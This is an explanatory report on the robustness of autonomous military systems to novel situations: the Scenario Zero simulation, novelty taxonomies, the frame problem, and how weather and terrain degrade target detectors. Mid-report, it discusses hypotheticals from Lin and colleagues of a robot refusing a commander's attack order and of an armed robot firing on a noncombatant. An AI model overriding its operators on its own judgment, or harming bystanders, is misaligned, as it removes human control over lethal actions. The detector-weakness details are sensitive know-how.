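# Robustness of autonomous systems to unanticipated situations: the open-world problem and large scenario databases

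## Open worlds, closed worlds and what counts as a new situation

Robustness is a machine's ability to keep performing well when its surroundings change in ways its designers did not prepare it for. It matters most for autonomous systems, which sense, decide and act for some period without a person directing each step. Examples include a drone that flies its own route and a driverless car. Engineers build and test these machines against situations they can describe, but in use, and above all in war, the machines also encounter kinds of objects, events and rules that nobody described. Researchers call this the open-world problem.

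*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated battle, Scenario Zero, that shows the problem in a simple form. An AI agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) controls a fighter jet on the blue side, which has to destroy a red ammunition store while evading two nearby surface-to-air missile launchers. As long as the missiles have the range the agent is used to, the jet completes its mission and survives. When their range is increased, they shoot the jet down before it can strike. The agent does not recognise that anything has changed and keeps sending aircraft on the same mission, where the launchers destroy them.

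This result comes from changing one number in a simulator, so it is weak evidence of how often real weapons would fail this way. Human forces also meet such surprises. Chadwick and colleagues recount that in NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, the Serbian troops were better equipped than expected. Their missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced the allies to fly higher than planned, where targets were harder to find, and they used missiles with radar emission control, which nobody had expected. The allies had to work all this out during the campaign, whereas the agent in Scenario Zero did not begin to solve a much easier problem.

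### What went wrong inside the loop

An autonomous system repeatedly senses, decides and acts. The US military divides this loop into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) identifies the lack of continuous human control over these steps as a key challenge for testers. The fault in Scenario Zero most likely lies in the orient step, where the agent interprets what it senses, because the agent knew where the launchers were but was wrong about their range.

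(The Pentagon's formal definition of an autonomous weapon system is narrower than the one used here. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. If a person picked the ammunition store as the target, Scenario Zero's jet might count as only semi-autonomous. It would fail in exactly the same way.)

The agent's assumption about the missiles' range is part of its model of the world. Engineers can write this model by hand, as rules and numbers for the things they know about and consider important; one line might set the maximum missile range at 50 kilometres. The system can also learn the model from many examples, with corrections for its wrong outputs, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains. A learned model may have hundreds of millions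 of adjustable numbers, most without any plain meaning, and no line that states the missile range. It captures the range only implicitly, because jets that kept a certain distance in the training battles survived. Both kinds of model become outdated when the range changes, but the hand-written one is easier to inspect and correct.

Until the range changed, Scenario Zero was a closed world, a setting in which the designers know every kind of object, event and rule that the system can meet. Chess and Go are closed worlds too. Classical machine learning is based on a closed-world assumption, which Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) describe in *AI Autonomy* as the assumption that every class of object a system meets in use also appeared in its training. In an open world, new kinds of objects, events or rules can appear. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page gives as examples an adversary's surprise actions,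 fluctuating weather and unfamiliar terrain. SAIL-ON was the US defence research agency's programme on novelty, now completed, and Scenario Zero came out of it.

Distribution shift is a change in the statistics of the inputs between training and use, such as more snow, fewer trucks or a different season. It can happen without any new kind of thing appearing. Scenario Zero is harder to detect because the inputs need not change at first. A jet 52 kilometres from a launcher receives the same readings as before, but they no longer mean that it is safe.

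Designers can try to keep a system inside the conditions they prepared it for. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions (area, weather, time, traffic or threat) in which the responsible authority has approved it to work. The term is most familiar from driverless cars. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the draft of the UN's global driving regulation, under which a manufacturer must describe the domain by geographic limits, type and condition of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first such global rules in June 2026. The idea carries over to war only in part, because an enemy controls and hides some of the conditions, such as "missiles with a range of up to 50 kilometres", and can change them to defeat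 the system. If the enemy fields a missile with a longer range, the jet can be outside its approved domain without having changed course.

The system should then fall back by stopping, retreating, aborting or asking a person, because it cannot continue by itself. A 2023 declaration on military AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by the time of the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Scenario Zero allows the agent to abort and gives half marks for an abort without losses. The agent never aborted, presumably because its model gave it no reason to.

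### New compared with what?

Chadwick and colleagues argue that nothing is novel in and of itself. In their example, an agent's model says that missiles fly at most 50 kilometres, so a missile that flies 51 is technically novel to that agent. An agent whose model says 60 would find the same missile ordinary. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) similarly gives an informal definition of novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) reports that the SAIL-ON programme defined novelty as a violation of a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of the outside world.

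A familiar object can also be novel in an unfamiliar context. Liu and colleagues distinguish absolute novelty (a tiger, for a system that has never seen one) from contextual novelty (a deer on a crowded city street, for a system that already recognizes deer).

One can put this into mathematics. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start from a measure *D* of how much two states of the world differ for the purposes of a task. A state *w* is then novel if

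min *D*(*e*, *w*) > *δ*,

where the minimum runs over every state *e* that the system has experienced so far and *δ* is a tolerance. In words: even the closest past experience is too far away. Take *D* to be the difference in missile range and let the system's experience end at 50 kilometres. With a tolerance of 2 kilometres, a 51-kilometre missile is nothing new and a 55-kilometre one is. People choose *D* and *δ*, so people partly decide what counts as novel.

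The choice affects how tests work in practice. Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing missile ranges from normal distributions with means of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres for easy, medium and hard novelties, and standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 kilometres respectively. If an agent's model already allows for ranges of up to 50 kilometres, half of the easy missiles and about one in 44 of the medium ones would fall within its expectations.

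Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object to defining novelty relative to an agent. If novelty depends on each agent's past, they argue, two agents with different pasts never face the same novelty and can't be compared fairly. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. That seems right for comparing systems. But whether a particular machine is ready for a particular battlefield depends on the gap between the battlefield and that machine's model, so this report uses "novelty" in the relative sense from here on.

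Plenty of novelties make no difference to the task. Boult and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard toy problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. They gave the agent wrong values for gravity or for the length of the pole. Within reasonable limits it balanced the pole as well as before, although its internal predictions were off. A steady sideways force on the cart was another matter: the further that force lay from what the agent assumed, the worse it did. Their yardstick is regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. They call a novelty that causes almost no regret "managed". (Chadwick and colleagues call the 51-kilometre missile a possible "nuisance" novelty and cite this framework for the word. There it means something else, a novelty whose regret comes out very differently when one judges by the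 true state of the world and when one judges by the sensor data.)

Whether one extra kilometre of range matters depends on the plan. It makes no difference to a jet that passes 70 kilometres from the launcher, but a jet that passes at 50.5 kilometres, just outside the old limit, may be shot down. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty relative to the plan, as a change that leaves the goal the same but breaks an assumption on which an otherwise successful course of action relied.

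Boult and colleagues also distinguish differences in the world from differences in the data that reach the system, which affects how to judge Scenario Zero. Before the first launch, if the jet's sensors cannot measure how far a missile could fly, the longer range is what they call imperceptible, and no agent could react to it. Once a missile has hit an aircraft at a distance that used to be safe, the evidence is in the data, and an agent that still treats the situation as normal is ignoring the novelty. On this reading, the first loss is excusable, but later losses are harder to excuse.

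### The eight-level hierarchy

A working group of the SAIL-ON programme sorted novelties by the part of the world they change. The table lists the group's eight levels, with the examples that Chadwick and colleagues wrote for Scenario Zero. The last column shows where weather, changes of terrain, civilians and new camouflage fit. Entries marked "inferred" are interpretations based only on the definitions; neither the working group nor any of the papers made these placements.

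| Level | What is new | In Scenario Zero | Weather, terrain, civilians, camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals | A town or embassy near the target | View-limiting terrain; civilian towns; camouflage over the store (inferred) |
| 2. Agents | Things or people with goals | Longer missile range; extra launchers | Individual civilians (inferred); camouflage on a launcher (inferred) |
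| 3. Actions | What other agents do | A launcher becomes mobile, or becomes a decoy | Civilians behaving in an unfamiliar way (inferred) |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between entities | A sensor breaks and sends nothing | A launcher on harder terrain or closer to a town |
| 5. Interactions | Changing behaviour that affects several entities | A launcher drives towards the jet; a sensor sends false data | |
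| 6. Rules (in another version, environments) | Constraints or conditions that affect everything | No-fire zones; a delay before every shot | Wind, darkness, temperature; fog and rain (inferred); mud across the whole area (inferred) |
| 7. Goals | What other agents want | Launchers stop guarding the store and hunt the jet | |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | An enemy fighter appears midway | A flood that cuts a road (inferred) |

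Weather fits clearly into only one version of the list. Doctor and colleagues call level 6 "rules", meaning global constraints on all entities, and rain does not fit that category well. Molineaux and colleagues reproduce a version from about January 2022 in which level 6 is "environments", with wind, darkness and temperature as examples. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles for testing agents, uses the same wording.

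Civilians fall under more than one level. A town is an object that the jet must not hit, and the people in it are agents by the group's definition because they have goals of their own. Camouflage fits the levels worst, because a net over a launcher changes what a sensor receives from it but not the launcher's range or purpose. Molineaux and colleagues, who translated the eight levels into formal logic, concede that their language cannot describe changes in what an agent can observe. This is a serious gap for military use, since concealment has long been part of war.

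Some of the published classifications are also debatable. An enemy fighter is surely an agent with a goal, yet Chadwick and colleagues classify its arrival as an event. They accept that some novelties fit several levels and choose the best fit. They also warn that novelties at higher levels are not necessarily harder to detect or handle, and Molineaux and colleagues keep the word "hierarchy" only for historical reasons. The list works best as a checklist for test programmes, since one that varies only objects and agents leaves six kinds of novelty untested.

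### Foreseen, noticed, handled

Whether a system can cope with the unexpected combines three questions that have separate answers: whether anyone foresaw the situation, whether the system detects it, and whether the system acts acceptably.

Before the mission, people have to anticipate the situations a system may meet. They write scenarios, which are structured descriptions of a situation and how it unfolds (place, conditions, actors, actions, events), and collect them in a scenario database, which engineers search for material to train or test a system. Coverage is the share of the situations a system may meet that the database represents, under some stated measure. Good coverage is difficult because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A longer missile range is hardly a rare situation, and Chadwick and colleagues call it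 an obvious oversight to assume that the range will never change.

During the mission, the system itself has to detect that a situation is new. Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs that are unlike the training data. Unlike Scenario Zero's agent, which detected too little, an underwater robot that Doctor and colleagues describe detected far too much. In its simulator, every change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the surroundings. Readings in the open sea are noisy, so a robot built on that assumption reports one discrepancy after another and may replan endlessly, freeze, drift off course and lose contact with its crew. The robot could carry out practically no useful task until its developers simplified the sensor data.

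A system can act acceptably through adaptation, a change of behaviour during operation that restores performance, or through a fallback. Some fallbacks end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped or withdrawn state that reduces danger. Others use remote assistance, where a distant person advises or approves while the machine keeps control of its own movement. A system does not strictly need to detect that a situation is new to act acceptably. The pole-balancing agent performed well under unfamiliar gravity without detecting the difference.

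A system that notices a new situation may still respond badly to it. Singh and colleagues gave seven language models computer tasks in which they had secretly changed one condition, for instance by making a folder read-only. Average success fell by between 16 and 31 percentage points across three sets of tasks. On one set, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in roughly 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. When the researchers stated the exact change in the instructions, so that the models didn't have to notice it themselves, the models recovered only 71.7% of the lost performance on average.

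These were office-like tasks on a computer, with no enemy and nobody in danger, so the percentages do not transfer to combat, though the separation between noticing and responding probably does. The tests also included only changes that left the task solvable. In war, a change may make the mission impossible, and the acceptable action is sometimes to abandon it.

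## Why every contingency cannot be written down in advance

One extra rule might have saved the later jets in Scenario Zero: if a missile hits an aircraft at a distance that used to be safe, assume that the missiles now fly further and keep away. An engineer who has seen the failure can write that rule in minutes, but three obstacles prevent designers from preparing a robot for war by writing enough rules of this kind. Every rule has more exceptions than anyone can state, there are more combinations of conditions than any test programme can cover, and rules that are each correct can conflict. The obstacles need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not help with another. For instance, faster computers can test more combinations, but they don't identify which exception is missing.

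### The rowboat and the bomb

The computer scientist John McCarthy uses a rowboat to illustrate what he calls the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). A program that plans journeys might contain the rule that a person can cross a river in a rowboat. This holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken, and fit each other. The program must establish every listed condition before it can apply the rule, so a long list makes the rule almost impossible to use. However long the list, anyone can still think of a requirement it omits. In a hypothetical military version, a ground robot can use a bridge only if the bridge is standing, strong enough, clear of mines, not under fire, and not a decoy.

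The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, one for the effect of painting an object and one for the effect of moving it. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, people expect it to still be blue. The two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The designer therefore has to add frame axioms, which state what an action does not change. With *M* actions and *N* properties, almost *M* × *N* of them are needed. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000, most of them stating obvious facts such as "turning the turret does not change the weather".

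In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "frame problem" broadly, for the difficulty of finding what matters among all the facts a machine has stored. He imagines three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb sit on the same wagon. The first robot, R1, pulls out the wagon and brings the bomb with it. R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon but had not deduced that pulling the wagon would move the bomb too. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb explodes after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and while it is working out how many times the wheels will turn. The last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant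 implications to a list of things to ignore until the bomb explodes.

Knowing the odds would not save R1D1 either. Dennett supposes it has a correct probability for everything, such as 0.997 that the bomb stays on the moving wagon, 0.7864 that the wheels make a noise, and 0.999996 that the room contains no live elephants. It would still have to find the one number that matters before time ran out.

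This is a fable about machines that reason by explicit deduction, and few robots today work that way. Dennett does mention a real one that did, an early version of Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI. Shakey could go through all its frame axioms because it worked in something close to a closed world, with surroundings so bare that it had very few things to consider.

### Defaults, and what they leave out

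People plan to row a boat without first checking the rowlocks. They assume that things are normal and change their minds if they learn otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot reproduce this reasoning because it is monotonic, meaning that any conclusion that follows from a set of facts *A* also follows from any larger set that contains *A*. Learning a new fact therefore can never remove an earlier conclusion.

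Default reasoning drops that restriction. In an article on default logic, Antoniou gives as perhaps the best example the presumption of innocence, under which the accused is assumed innocent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Evidence of guilt cancels the conclusion without making the rule false. A planner can likewise assume that the boat is usable unless it has evidence to the contrary.

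McCarthy's own proposal, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to such conclusions. Let *P* be some property, such as being a thing that prevents the crossing, and let *A*(*P*) be the known facts about it. Circumscribing *P* means adding, for any property *Φ* that one can put in its place,

[*A*(*Φ*) ∧ ∀*x*(*Φ*(*x*) → *P*(*x*))] → ∀*x*(*P*(*x*) → *Φ*(*x*)).

The formula means that if a property *Φ* covers no more than *P* and fits the facts just as well, then *P* covers nothing beyond *Φ*. *P* therefore applies to as few things as the facts allow. If the facts do not require anything to prevent the crossing, *Φ* can be a property that nothing has, and it follows that nothing prevents the crossing. This conclusion no longer follows once we add the facts that the boat leaks and that leaks prevent crossings.

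Circumscription improves on listing every exception inside every rule, but McCarthy acknowledges that its conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Outside puzzles, he regards it as a rule of conjecture. Suppose that Scenario Zero's agent reasoned this way from the facts that missiles fly at most 50 kilometres and that the nearest launcher is 52 kilometres from its route. It would conjecture that nothing prevents the strike, and the jet would be shot down even though the reasoning contained no error.

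A program also can't reason about an exception it can't represent. McCarthy's method requires a category for the unnamed "somethings" that might prevent an action, which at least lets a program record that something is wrong with the boat without knowing what. The program still needs a rule connecting what it observes to that something. Without such a rule, a program that has terms for missiles and weather but none for a laser that blinds cameras can't treat a white image as a sign that something is wrong. Probabilities don't solve this problem, because people usually settle on the normal interpretation before they have listed the strange possibilities, let alone estimated how likely they are.

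(Defaults can also go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with missing facts. In the Yale shooting problem of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and fires. A naive version of the logic accepts, as an equally good story, that the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Logicians have since found ways round this.)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the narrow problem of stating what actions leave unchanged is more or less solved. The problem of relevance remains open, because what matters about an action depends on the context. When a cup is taken out of a cupboard, the relevant change for a tea-making robot is that it can now fill the cup, while for a cleaning robot it is that it can now wipe the shelf. A search engine can find every page about bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but something else has to determine that they are worth looking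 up. The solutions to the narrow problem also rely on the assumption that most things stay as they are. That is reasonable when somebody paints a chair, but a detonating bomb, according to the same entry, changes most things in a room. The assumption is therefore weakest in the kind of situation this report is about.

Another approach stores stereotyped situations, each with its normal features and expected variations. Dennett grants that such systems do fairly well when events match these expectations, but says that they typically cannot recover gracefully when events don't. In war, an enemy works hard to create situations outside those expectations. Designers patch each failure, and Dennett compares every patch to a bet that future events will follow the same patterns. People also overlook obvious flaws in their plans, he admits, but they get by because they check often as they go and can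 fall back on a deeper understanding.

### Nine million combinations and one missing factor

Designers might give up on perfect rules and simply test every case. Take ten factors, such as weather, light, ground, speed, number of launchers, civilians nearby, radio quality, target type, camouflage and smoke, and allow each only five values. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

At one minute of simulation each, day and night, the tests take 9,765,625 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 18.6 years.

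The number of combinations grows too quickly to simulate them all. Ten factors with five possible values each give about 9.8 million combinations, which a thousand simulators running in parallel could finish in a week at one minute per run. Each new factor multiplies the count by five, so fifteen factors give about 30.5 billion combinations and would keep the same simulators busy for 58 years. Testers can reduce the number of runs with statistical sampling or with covering arrays, which make every pair or triple of values appear at least once.

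Describing a battle with ten fixed values also assumes that none of those factors changes during it. If every factor can take a different value in each half of the mission, the number of combinations is squared, to about 95 trillion, which would take some 181,000 years on the same thousand machines. If the change can come at any of sixty moments instead of only at halftime, the number grows roughly sixtyfold.

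All these figures are based on a given list of factors. Missile range is not among the ten above, so it would stay at 50 kilometres in all 9,765,625 runs, and Scenario Zero's agent could pass them all. Adding range as a factor with values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 kilometres would not help, and neither would more computing power, because someone first has to think of including a 60-kilometre missile.

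Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) doubt that anyone can certify a military robot as free of errors. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report funded by the US Office of Naval Research, they argue that nobody can anticipate everything that happens on a battlefield, and that the robot's program may run to millions of lines. Ordinary users routinely find new errors in commercial software after its testers have finished.

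### When correct rules conflict

Even a complete list of conditions would not guarantee good behaviour, because a robot follows many rules at once and they can conflict. Lin and colleagues discuss this problem in relation to top-down programming, in which designers turn a set of rules or an ethical theory into an algorithm. In one of their examples, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside. It is also programmed to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses the order. Obeying legitimate orders and sparing civilians are both sound rules for an army, and the robot may well have better information about the house than the officer does. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the robot should obey.

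If someone foresees a conflict between two rules, a designer can write a tie-breaker, but it settles only that conflict. A hundred rules make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a given pair may conflict only in circumstances that their designers never imagined.

Repairs can open new holes as well. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Read literally, it obliges the robot to guard everybody against every small risk, and the robot never gets round to its job. Asimov considered striking out the part about inaction. Lin and colleagues point out what could happen then: a robot starts an automatic firing sequence, watches a noncombatant wander into the line of fire and carries on, because no rule requires it to stop. (The First Law is no use for armed robots in any case, since they are meant to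 harm some people.)

Lin and colleagues draw on thought experiments and science fiction, which are thin evidence, but they also cite power failures. In 2003, by their account, a single fallen tree set off a cascade of computer-initiated blackouts across the eastern United States and Canada, which affected tens of millions of customers and left people practically no time to intervene. Each shutdown presumably followed a sensible rule about protecting nearby equipment. The case shows that automatic responses can spread harm faster than people can step in. It is weak evidence of how often military rules would conflict, because a power grid has no enemy and its rules are far simpler than the laws of war.

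Replacing the rules with a single instruction to choose the action with the best consequences would, in theory, remove the conflicts between them, but the machine would then have to predict the consequences of every option and may not finish in time. Lin and colleagues regard this as a version of the frame problem.

They expect early military robots to do narrow jobs in limited settings, where a few basic rules may be enough to start with. In their view, the robots need only behave better than human soldiers do. They still prefer a hybrid of rules and learning, because a robot with only rules may "simply do horrible things" in a situation its programmers did not foresee.

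### Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

In the 1980s a computer program diagnosed Douglas Lenat's Chevrolet with measles, a story he loved to tell, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). The program presumably had rules about symptoms but none saying that cars do not catch diseases. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down by hand in a form a machine could use.

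Cyc's entries are facts too obvious to print in a textbook. Lenat (1995) gives examples: nobody eats while asleep; a person's nose is normally visible and the heart is not; half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is no longer a table. By then Cyc held about a million of them. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes later totals from an essay by Yuxi Liu: about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The counts of rules and assertions may not be quite comparable, but the list clearly kept growing well past the size at which Lenat had hoped to finish.

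Lenat planned to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand only until the system could learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. Liu concludes that Cyc never reached that point and that the project failed. Cyc did become a working system with paying users, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covered its commercial use through the company Lucid. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make this kind of AI work.

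Cyc was meant to achieve human-like intelligence, so its failure does not prove that nobody can write an adequate list for one robot on one mission. Lenat's task was easier in another respect, because facts about noses and peanut butter stay true, whereas a fact about missile range becomes outdated when the enemy buys a better missile. Nobody knows how much common-sense knowledge there is in total, so nobody can say what share of it the 30 million assertions represent. A system with a large store of facts must also find the right one in time. Dennett warned in the year Cyc began that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff if it cannot do this.

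### Learning instead of listing

The best reply is that designers no longer need to write the list. They train a model on many examples, and it generalises, producing sensible outputs for inputs it was not trained on. Lin and colleagues argued in 2008 that learning may let a robot respond to new situations, since designers cannot predict them all. The argument is much stronger now that large language models handle everyday facts like those in the peanut-butter example without anyone entering them one by one. Learning also makes the number of possible combinations much less of a problem, because a jet trained separately in rain and at dusk may well manage rain at dusk without training on the combination.

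Generalising works, though, only if new situations resemble the training examples in the respects that matter for the task, and the model has learned those respects rather than others that happened to accompany them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with an invented colour word, "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects to the frame problem. A thing is grue if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so past observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". The examples alone do not determine which description to apply to new cases.

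Scenario Zero's agent is in the same position. Suppose that in all its training battles the missiles flew up to 50 kilometres. The rules "launchers are harmless beyond 50 kilometres" and "launchers are harmless beyond the range of their missiles" fit those battles equally well. They give different answers only when the range changes, so a million more battles with the same missiles would not distinguish them. A designer could vary the range during training, but would have to think of doing so, and would therefore still need to anticipate contingencies when choosing the training data. A model with broad general knowledge might already represent the fact that missiles differ in range, which would help if it used that fact at the right moment.

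Learning also makes a robot less predictable. Lin and colleagues remark that if designers could foresee what a robot would learn, they would program it in and skip the learning. A robot that relies on experience alone has no other rules to fall back on in situations its experience doesn't cover, and there it will probably perform as badly as a robot following rules written for a different situation.

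## How weather, terrain and camouflage defeat recognition

An object detector is a learned model that finds and labels objects in sensor data. A combat robot may need one to tell a tank from a truck, or firm ground from a ditch. Every learned model depends on new data resembling its training examples, and snow, jungle or a net over a vehicle can remove that resemblance. The resulting errors are hard to catch because the detector often gives a wrong label a high confidence score.

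### From pixels to a confident answer

An image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A thermal camera supplies a similar grid for the heat that objects give off, and software can arrange radar echoes by distance and direction in much the same way. The steps that follow are roughly the same for all of these sensors:

1. The first layers of the network multiply neighbouring numbers by learned weights and add up the results. The sums are large where the grid contains certain simple patterns, such as an edge.
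2. Later layers combine these sums, so that some outputs become large for a wheel, say, or a gun barrel. No engineer picks these features. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs separate the examples.
3. For each region that may contain an object, the network calculates one raw score per class.
4. A formula converts the raw scores into confidence scores between 0 and 1.
5. The software reports the regions whose confidence exceeds a threshold and drops the others.

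A common formula for step 4 is the softmax. If class *i* has the raw score *z*ᵢ, its confidence is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)].

Suppose a detector has three classes, tank, truck and rock, and a picture of a tank produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The confidence in "tank" is then about 94%. A picture of a farm machine absent from the training data produces raw scores of −6, −9 and −10. The machine fits every class poorly, but "tank" leads by the same margins as before, so the confidence is again about 94%. The softmax function calculates confidence from the differences between the scores, so the result doesn't show how well even the best class fits.

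Engineers can reduce this problem by adding a "background" class or by scoring each class separately, so that every score can be low at once. But the network also learns the background class from examples, and a strange object with a few strong tank features will still score highly as a tank. Confidence can rise as the input gets stranger. In many networks, once an input is far enough outside the training range, the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to the distance. Tripling the scores 4, 1 and 0 to 12, 3 and 0 raises the confidence from 94% to 99.99%.

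Engineers can also adjust the recognition system's confidence scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. The adjustment is based on the data they have, so it holds for scenes similar to those in the data and may fail on others.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes a US Air Force test in which an experimental target-recognition program failed. The program had first worked with data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant, where it searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost straight above, and had it search for several missiles. It was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles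 all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which change caused the failure.

Objects the detector misses are worse in one respect, because they produce no score for anyone to doubt. The operator's screen looks the same whether the field is empty or the detector has discarded a tank at step 5.

### Weather

Weather changes the numbers in the grid before the network has done anything with them. How it does so depends on the physics of the sensor. (Lidar, in the table, measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses.)

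| | Ordinary camera | Thermal camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | White cover hides edges; flakes clutter the image | Snow masks warm surfaces, though an uncovered engine may stand out | Flakes return false echoes | Wet snow weakens the signal and changes the echo from the ground |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Often sees further than an ordinary camera in thin fog, but not in thick fog | Droplets return early echoes and distant objects vanish | Little effect |
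| Rain | Drops on the lens distort shapes | Wet surfaces drift towards the same temperature | Wet ground reflects pulses away from the sensor | Heavy rain weakens short wavelengths and adds clutter |
| Dust | Much like fog | Often sees through thin dust | A cloud can look like a solid object | Little effect |
| Low sun | Glare washes out detail; long shadows resemble objects | Around dawn and dusk, objects and ground can have the same temperature | Sunlight adds noise | Practically no effect |

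Radar handles most of these conditions best, but it usually gives the least detail about shape, which a detector needs to tell a tank from a truck.

Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, measured how simulated weather affects a thermal detector. They took a widely used detector trained on colour photographs, trained it further on thermal images of pedestrians from surveillance cameras, and then digitally altered the test images. Their score, from 0 to 100, rises as the detector finds more of the people and falls with false detections. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. The table shows results for four ways of training the same detector.

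| Training | Unaltered images | Fog | Snow | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs only | 71.2 | 59.6 | 33.7 | 47.5 |
| Whole network retrained on thermal images | 93.7 | 50.9 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Only the last layers retrained | 91.8 | 87.1 | 69.9 | 51.5 |
| Average of the weights from the first two rows | 96.1 | 84.5 | 66.0 | 10.6 |

Retraining the whole network on thermal images raised the detector's score by 22 points on unaltered images but lowered it by 20 points in snow. A buyer who compared the two versions only on unaltered images would choose the retrained one, which does worse than the original in all three altered conditions. The retraining presumably overwrote general features that the network had learned from photographs and that still worked in snow. Averaging the original and retrained weights recovers most of the loss in snow but leaves the detector nearly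 useless when the contrast changes.

These drops probably don't predict real ones well. Medeiros and colleagues used the most severe of five levels of alteration and standard effects developed for ordinary photographs, whereas real snow also changes the temperature of what it lands on. The comparison between training methods is more informative than the size of any single drop.

Evidence from real operations comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage and later extended to satellite images and targeting. Air Force Times reported in 2026, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024, that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The report gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, who would surely do worse too, so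 the gap there is unknown. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, mentions Ukrainian snow among the things that Maven's algorithms handled poorly.

Accounts of Maven's accuracy also differ. UAS Vision reports that in Maven's first combat trials, in December 2017, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time at first and about 80% just over a week later, after several software updates in the field. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, and that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Both accounts could be accurate. A detector that correctly labels 80 of 100 vehicles but also labels 120 trees as vehicles finds 80% of the vehicles, yet 60% of its detections are wrong.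 *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometre.

Maven was still useful despite these problems. In an incident from Manson's book, an analyst needed 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. On its busiest day in Ukraine, the American corps that used Maven passed along 267 possible targets, according to Kraus.

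Better sensors can also reduce the cover that weather provides. Axe (2026), in *The Russians Attacked Under Fog*, reports that Ukraine's Dart drones see through fog, although a few of the attacking Russian soldiers slipped past them. An autonomous system that uses such a sensor also needs a detector trained on the sensor's images.

### Ground

One way terrain affects recognition is by changing the background. Maven models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people moved in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Since people look much the same in both countries, the models had probably learned to rely partly on how a person contrasts with dust.

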